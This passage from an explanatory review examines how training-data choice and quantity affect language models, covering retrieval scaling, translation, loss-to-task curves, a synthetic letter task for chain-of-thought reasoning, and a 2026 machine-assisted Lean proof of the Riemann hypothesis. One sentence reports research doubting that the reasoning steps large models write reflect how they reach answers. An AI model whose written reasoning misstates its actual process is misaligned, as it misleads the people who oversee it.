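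"Unfiltered text" also means different things in the two studies. In the Apple study, a model trained without selection uses all of RefinedWeb or Nemotron-CC, which other people have already cleaned. Mohri and colleagues treat RefinedWeb as one of their filters, which removes 87% of the raw tokens. The Apple results therefore provide no evidence for or against training on the raw crawl.

Another difference is that Mohri and colleagues mainly report loss on broad collections of text, while the Apple study reports accuracy on ten tests that its data selection can target. This is probably not the main reason for their different conclusions, since both groups used some of the same test questions and Mohri and colleagues found roughly the same trend on those as in their loss results.

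Large projects now fall between the two cases. According to the Apple study, developers often train on 15 trillion tokens or more, while the top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains only 630 billion. The formula for repeated text, again with r₁ set to 15, gives a rough idea of what different filters would leave for a run of 15 trillion tokens:

| Share of Nemotron-CC kept | Different tokens | Passes | Worth in new tokens of the same kind |
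|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 trillion | 24 | 8.0 trillion |
| 30% | 1.9 trillion | 8 | 12.4 trillion |
| 100% | 6.3 trillion | 2.4 | 14.6 trillion |

By this estimate, the top tenth is better than the whole collection only if each of its tokens is worth more than about 1.8 average tokens. That is more plausible for a model meant to answer school science questions than for one that mainly has to follow ordinary prose.

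## Language models on tasks unlike their training data

Developers can select school science pages only if they know that their model will face school science questions. Often they don't know, and they hope that enough text of any kind will prepare the model for tasks unlike that text. The evidence from search engines is fairly encouraging, but experiments on translation and artificial reasoning tasks show that this approach can fail badly.

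### Search in unfamiliar collections

A *dense retrieval* model turns each query and each passage into a list of numbers, then ranks passages by how closely their lists match the query's. *Scaling Laws For Dense Retrieval* (2024) measured how such models improve with more training examples. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) used the same design in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* to test whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of search.

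The researchers started with BERT-Base, a small language model pretrained on general text. They trained it further on random samples of 30,000 to 480,000 pairs from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches matched with passages that answer them. They then tested it out of distribution on BEIR, 18 collections covering nine kinds of retrieval task, none of which it had been trained on. They also ran a Chinese version of the experiment, with tests on shopping, video, medicine and news.

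In both languages, the loss on unfamiliar collections fell as the number of pairs grew, following a power law with an error floor. The English floor was 0.08 on the unfamiliar collections and 0.05 on MS MARCO itself. The fit was very close (R² of 0.998), but a curve with three coefficients usually fits five points closely.

Liu and colleagues conclude that extra data helps out-of-distribution performance more than in-distribution performance. Whether it does depends on how one counts. They also fitted a formula that combines the effects of model size and data size. For a model the size of BERT-Base, it gives these losses:

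| Test | 30,000 pairs | 480,000 pairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.155 | 0.096 | 0.059, or 38% |
| Unfamiliar collections and altered passages | 0.458 | 0.364 | 0.094, or 21% |

The second row averages BEIR with a test on passages that an attacker has altered to rank higher. The extra data reduced error more on the harder tests in absolute terms, but by a smaller proportion.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset helps because it contains more kinds of examples, so the model learns a more stable boundary between relevant and irrelevant passages. People search the web for almost anything, so a larger random sample of their searches covers more of the subjects in BEIR. The experiment therefore shows that more data helps when the source is broad, but it doesn't separate the effect of adding pairs from the effect of adding subjects.

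Repetition may also have contributed to the results. Every model trained for 10,000 steps, so a model with 30,000 pairs trained on each pair 16 times as often as a model with 480,000. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) notes that existing retrieval laws assume training uses each example once, which is rarely true in practice.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the human queries with machine-written ones, the loss on unfamiliar collections followed the same pattern. Human queries gave the best results, but queries from generative models came close.

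It is unclear how far the improvement continues. *ScalingNote* (2024), a study of search on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, found that the benefit of more data shrank as the training set approached 100 million examples. Liu and colleagues estimate that improving a leading 7-billion-parameter retriever by 10% on both familiar and unfamiliar searches would take ten times the data and a model with 175 billion parameters. Their estimate is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 90 million parameters.

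### English text for French translation

More text can also make a model worse at its eventual task. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on web text in one or two languages. A full run used about 130 billion tokens, without repeating any. At several points in each run, they *fine-tuned* a copy of the model, training it further on examples of translation from English into German, French or Romanian.

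They measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts how many of the model's word sequences, up to four words long, also appear in a human translation. To describe how well the pretraining text suited a task, they defined an alignment score:

$$A = P_s P_d + 0.7\,P_s + 0.8\,P_d$$

Here P_s is the share of the pretraining text in the source language and P_d is the share in the language the model has to write. For translation from English into French, the results with small and medium fine-tuning sets were as follows:

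| Pretraining text | Alignment score | BLEU as pretraining continued |
|---|---|---|
| Half English, half French | 1.0 | Rose steadily |
| French only | 0.8 | Rose steadily |
| English only | 0.7 | Rose, then became erratic and sometimes fell |
| German only | 0 | Stopped following the rising curve |
| Romanian only | 0 | Stopped following the rising curve |

The prediction loss on the translation data fell in every row. A team that watched only the loss would have concluded that more English text was helping. Isik and colleagues traced the fall in BLEU to fewer matching word sequences rather than to translations that were too short, but they did not find out why the model's wording got worse.

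The alignment score is only a rough guide to when this happens. French text alone was almost as good as the balanced mixture, and Isik and colleagues take this to suggest that a model benefits most from text in the language it translates into. Yet for translation into German, BLEU rose steadily even when all the pretraining text was French or Romanian. Those models performed worse than models whose pretraining text included German, but the additional French or Romanian text did not harm them.

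How much pretraining helped depended on the size of the fine-tuning set. With 42 million or 210 million tokens of English–French translations, the choice of pretraining text mattered a great deal, though poorly matched text still partly made up for the shortage of translations. With 21 billion tokens, pretraining of any kind added little or nothing.

The models trained on less and more English text came from earlier and later points in the same runs, so those trained on more text had also trained for more steps. The experiment therefore can't show whether the harm came from the extra text or the extra training steps.

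### Equal loss on general text, unequal loss on tasks

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined what determines the relationship between loss on general text and performance on a task. It used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in training. Several of the researchers had also run the experiments that removed drawings from LAION, and they borrowed the method of plotting results on one test against results on another from research on images.

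For each model, they plotted the loss on general text against the loss on the correct answers to test questions. The points followed a curve of this form:

$$L_{\text{task}}\approx K\,(L_{\text{text}}-E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{task}}$$

The two E terms are error floors, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. As a model trains on more of the same text, it moves down its curve, so its task loss falls too. Model size and training settings had almost no effect on the curve. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a very different design, didn't change it much either. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially.

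The losses of three Llama models, each with 417 million parameters, show how large the effect can be. Each model trained on about 8 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu (web pages chosen for their educational value), C4 (a general web collection) or a version of The Pile (a mixture of sources such as papers and code).

| Training text | General text | Exam questions (MMLU) | Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Average of five tests |
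|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.68 |

The C4 and FineWeb-Edu models predicted general text equally well, but the FineWeb-Edu model, which was trained on educational pages, had a much lower average loss on the tests. A smaller FineWeb-Edu model had a worse loss on general text (3.67), but its average test loss of 4.36 was still lower than that of the larger C4 model.

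The average overstates how broadly FineWeb-Edu outperformed C4. About five sixths of its advantage came from the exam questions, and some of that may reflect familiarity with their format. The C4 model did slightly better on everyday scenes and physical common sense. The best training text depended on the test, as did the best image source in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison.

According to these results, more C4 text would lower the C4 model's loss on exam questions, but the loss would follow a worse curve than that of the model trained on educational pages. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were small and used at most 8.4 billion tokens of text, so they do not show whether the curves for different texts meet at the scale of current models. They also had no training after pretraining, and such training can change how a model answers questions.

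### A reasoning task made of letters

A web crawl contains so many kinds of text that it is hard to say how far any test lies from it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by inventing a task and training models only on that. They wanted to test *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

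The task has two operations on strings of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. If a problem asks for a rotation and then a shift, APPLE becomes NCCYR and then CCYRN. The models learned to write both the intermediate string and the answer. Zhao and colleagues then tested them on pairs of operations that were missing from the training data:

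| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Responses entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate | Rotate–rotate | 100% |
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 0.01% |
| Rotate–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% |
| Rotate–rotate | Shift–shift | 0% |

In the second row, the models had practised both operations, each in first and second position, but when asked to shift twice they almost always gave the wrong final answer, even though their written steps were always right. When models trained only on rotate–shift faced shift–rotate, every final answer was correct, because the order makes no difference to the result, but every set of steps was wrong. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a growing body of research that casts doubt on whether the steps written by much larger reasoning models reflect how they reach their answers.

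Small changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters until the result had four. In another test, Zhao and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and changed the mix of one-step and two-step problems. Increasing the share of one-step problems improved performance on them but harmed performance on two-step problems.

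Zhao and colleagues repaired a model's failure on a pair missing from its training data by fine-tuning it on data that included the pair. The model learned the pair quickly even when only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data showed it.

They also prove an upper bound on the loss in a new setting. Like Ben-David and colleagues' bound, it contains a distance term that more examples do not shrink. But if the test pair never occurs in training, this bound is at least twice the largest loss a model can have, so it is consistent with any result, including a perfect score. The evidence that models fail comes from the experiments, and the main ones changed the kind of training data rather than the number of examples.

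### Do toy models say anything about large ones?

In a blog post about the study, Goedecke wrote that he was "unconvinced that you can draw broad conclusions about reasoning models from the toy example". One of his reasons was that reasoning probably requires language, which the letter task doesn't involve.

The task's lack of variety is at least as serious a problem. Two operations make only four ordered pairs, so training on three of them gives a model little evidence that operations can follow one another in any order. The model can do equally well in training by learning three separate procedures. A model trained on hundreds of operations in thousands of combinations could not memorize a procedure for each combination so easily. Robot policies likewise worked well in new rooms only after training in many rooms.

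Zhao and colleagues checked whether size changes the result. Models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch, behaved like the small ones. So did two existing language models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion), after fine-tuning on the letter task. These results address the objection about size better than the one about variety. The two existing models gave random answers to these problems before fine-tuning, so the experiment measured what they had learned from a few kinds of letter puzzle rather than from their pretraining text.

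Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial task may miss the richness of natural language. They also note that outsiders cannot measure how far a question is from a commercial model's training data when that data is secret.

### Proofs that no training text contained

Mathematics provides much stronger evidence that models can do more than repeat patterns from their training text. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 150 years.

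Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the code proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and several independent programs checked the logic.

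The proof runs to 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Williams also describes two solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released one in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

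The training text cannot have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. Claude must have helped to produce something new that was not a small variation on a known answer. The failures in the letter task, where one extra letter was enough to cause errors, therefore do not represent what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

However, a new result may still be close to the training distribution. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide to the argument that is still in preparation, includes a census of the published results that the Lean proof uses. The proof draws heavily on existing number theory, much of which was presumably in Claude's training text. As with Li and colleagues' five-element crystals, many individual steps could lie within the training distribution even if nobody had combined them before. Measuring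 this would require Claude's training data.

The proof also does not show what a larger sample of text contributed, because much else had changed. Older language models learned mainly by predicting text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own solutions, so its training distribution extends beyond text that people wrote.

People also run these models differently now. In August 2026, Anthropic published a smaller result about the zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis. The result came from a request for Claude to prove the hypothesis itself, which it could not do at the time. Anthropic's annotated record of the work shows that one session coordinated many copies of Claude, some of which refereed the others' work. The company's mathematicians then examined the result, and another employee worked with Claude to translate it into Lean.

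Human guidance is another difference. Alpöge suggested the simplified setting from which the Riemann proof grew, before Claude got ahead of him. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that it is hard to know how much of Alpöge's record with AI reflects skill in using the systems and how much reflects access to better models and more computing power.

Checking may matter most, because it changes how good a model has to be. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is

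$$1-0.999^{5000}\approx 99.3\%$$

A reliable checker can then pick out the correct proof. A user who took a single answer without a checker would be right 0.1% of the time. A system with a checker can therefore solve problems on which its model nearly always fails. The same checker can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model can practice on problems that have no written solutions.

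*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would include a lot, such as much of programming, but it would not directly help the letting website, which can't check a forecast of next year's rents until next year.

### More practice problems or more kinds of problem

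In reinforcement learning, developers also have to choose between adding more problems of the same kind and adding new kinds of problems. The right kind of variety helped Korniak and colleagues' simulated robots more than extra attempts did. It also helped the language models in *DIVE* more than extra search tasks did.

Neither result settles the question for mathematics, where a proof technique from one branch often works in another. A direct test would train several copies of one pretrained model, each with the same number of practice problems and the same computing power. Some copies would train on a single branch of mathematics and others on many, and all would be tested on a branch left out of the practice problems. Repeating the test with ten times as many practice problems would show whether more problems can make up for covering only one branch.
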